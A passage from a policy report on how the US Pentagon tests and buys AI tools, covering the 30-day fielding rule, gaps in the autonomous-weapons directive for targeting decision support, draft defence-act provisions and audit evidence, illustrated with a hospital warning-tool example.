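None of these rules sets a maximum error rate or a number of test cases, so the hospital group would have to specify its own 2% limit and 2,000 deteriorations in the contract.

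### The dispute over speed

The case for speed is that delay can do harm. An analyst with an outdated model could overlook a threat that a newer one would find. The Department of War argues that military AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, describes obstacles in testing and contracting as operational risks.

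Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the 30-day rule, agree that many of the barriers were long overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not expanded its capacity to evaluate models at the same rate. In May 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic over limits on the use of Claude, the Pentagon increased the number of AI vendors cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. It did not add test facilities, staff or legal support to match.

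They also cite a 2025 benchmark on which leading language models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. These figures are a poor guide to current models because of their age, but the wide range is still a reason to test each use separately. Kane and Chaudhry add that hurried testing can defeat its own purpose, because operators avoid tools whose failures nobody has documented.

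The hospital example shows why both sides can be right. Speed matters far more when people have no adequate tool than when they are replacing a good one with a slightly better one. About 200 patients a year suffer serious harm without a tool and five with one, so a 15-week delay in installing a first tool that works would lead to about 56 more cases. The same delay before a modest update would lead to less than one.

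A 30-day limit also restricts what a buyer can learn from new cases. The group sees about 820 deteriorations in that time. If it allowed up to nine misses, it could be 95% confident that any tool it accepted met the 2% limit, but it would reject a good tool with a 1% miss rate about 31% of the time. These figures assume that testing starts on the day of release and that installation takes no time.

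Buyers can reduce this conflict by preparing before a model comes out. The hospital could keep a hidden bank of recent cases, run a new version on them in a day, and use the rest of the month for a trial on the wards. It would have to replace some cases regularly so that the bank still resembled its current patients. A military buyer may find this harder, because it often cannot tell afterwards whether a recommended target was the right one.

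The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act, *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would write the 30-day goal into law, but only for platforms that serve many parts of the department. It would also require security testing, a register of each model's versions and performance, and compliance with existing test rules. This is sensible if the department separates access to a model from permission to use it for a dangerous task. Staff could then search documents with a new model after 30 days while testers were still examining its advice on targets.

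The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive the assessments that section 1533 requires, because Congress put them into law. It is less clear whether the Board could waive an individual test that the assessment team adds to its framework.

### Why the weapons directive leaves out decision support

The Pentagon first published Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and last updated it in 2023. Its requirements apply to systems that can select or attack targets, so they do not cover a tool that gives a planner a ranked list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways attribute this omission to an assumption that such tools preserve human judgement because they influence a decision to use force without carrying it out.

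That assumption was easier to defend when a planning staff did the work. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, explains that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another. An AI tool may consider the same factors, but the user can hardly see how it reached its answer. If a policy covers only the final decision to fire, the loss of these earlier checks will go unnoticed. The directive did not cover the targeting software that the US military used against Iran in 2026.

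NSPM-11 required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. The order does not specifically mention decision support. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that some congressional Democrats feared the update would weaken safety rules and human involvement. It also notes that the existing directive has no specific testing protocols for AI.

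Section 1513 of the House committee's draft would close the gap. It covers AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force, including tools for planning and choosing targets. Within a year of the act becoming law, the Pentagon would have to sort systems into categories by their consequences, autonomy, human involvement and type of mission. Each category would have its own approval and validation requirements.

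The draft also calls for procedures to field a system quickly after a material change to its software, model, data or "operational context", and for periodic reviews of approved uses. The context matters because a targeting tool can become less accurate in a new region even if nobody edits it. The draft's main weakness is that human involvement counts towards a system's category. Unless the Pentagon measures how many errors operators catch, it could give a dangerous tool a lenient category because a person signs the final order.

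The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would require "appropriate levels of human judgment" for autonomous weapons and military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The directive already uses this phrase, which does not specify anything a tester could measure. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favours updating the existing definitions. A separate bill would create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors, according to Vincent (2026) in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*.

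Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to make one named person accountable for each attack in which AI helped choose the target. They also want readable records of the system's reasoning, a legal review of each system, and purchasing standards that require vendors to declare the limits of their systems' interpretability. The records would help investigators, provided they match what the model actually did.

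Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general quoted by Air & Space Forces Magazine, supports oversight but worries that officials will be slow to relax restrictions as the tools improve. Periodic reviews could address this if they let officials move a system to a more lenient category as well as a stricter one.

### Whether buyers do the checks

The available audit evidence is discouraging but indirect. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that by February 2026, a month after the department adopted the 30-day rule, the office had filled only three of its ten authorised posts.

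The armed services and individual programmes also do their own testing, so empty posts do not prove that systems went untested. But three people could hardly examine many models closely or notice when a programme had skipped a test. Kane and Chaudhry add that the Pentagon missed its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects and said nothing publicly about their status. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether faster purchasing has produced tools that work.

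An auditor could check the hospital group more directly by choosing five dates at random. For each date, the auditor would ask which version of the tool was running and look for a test report on that exact version. They would also compare that month's share of surgical patients with the 30% limit in the safety case, and ask who had authority to suspend the tool that night. Finally, they would ask that person to switch to the previous version during a drill, because the rollback clause gives patients no protection if it takes a day to find somebody who knows how.
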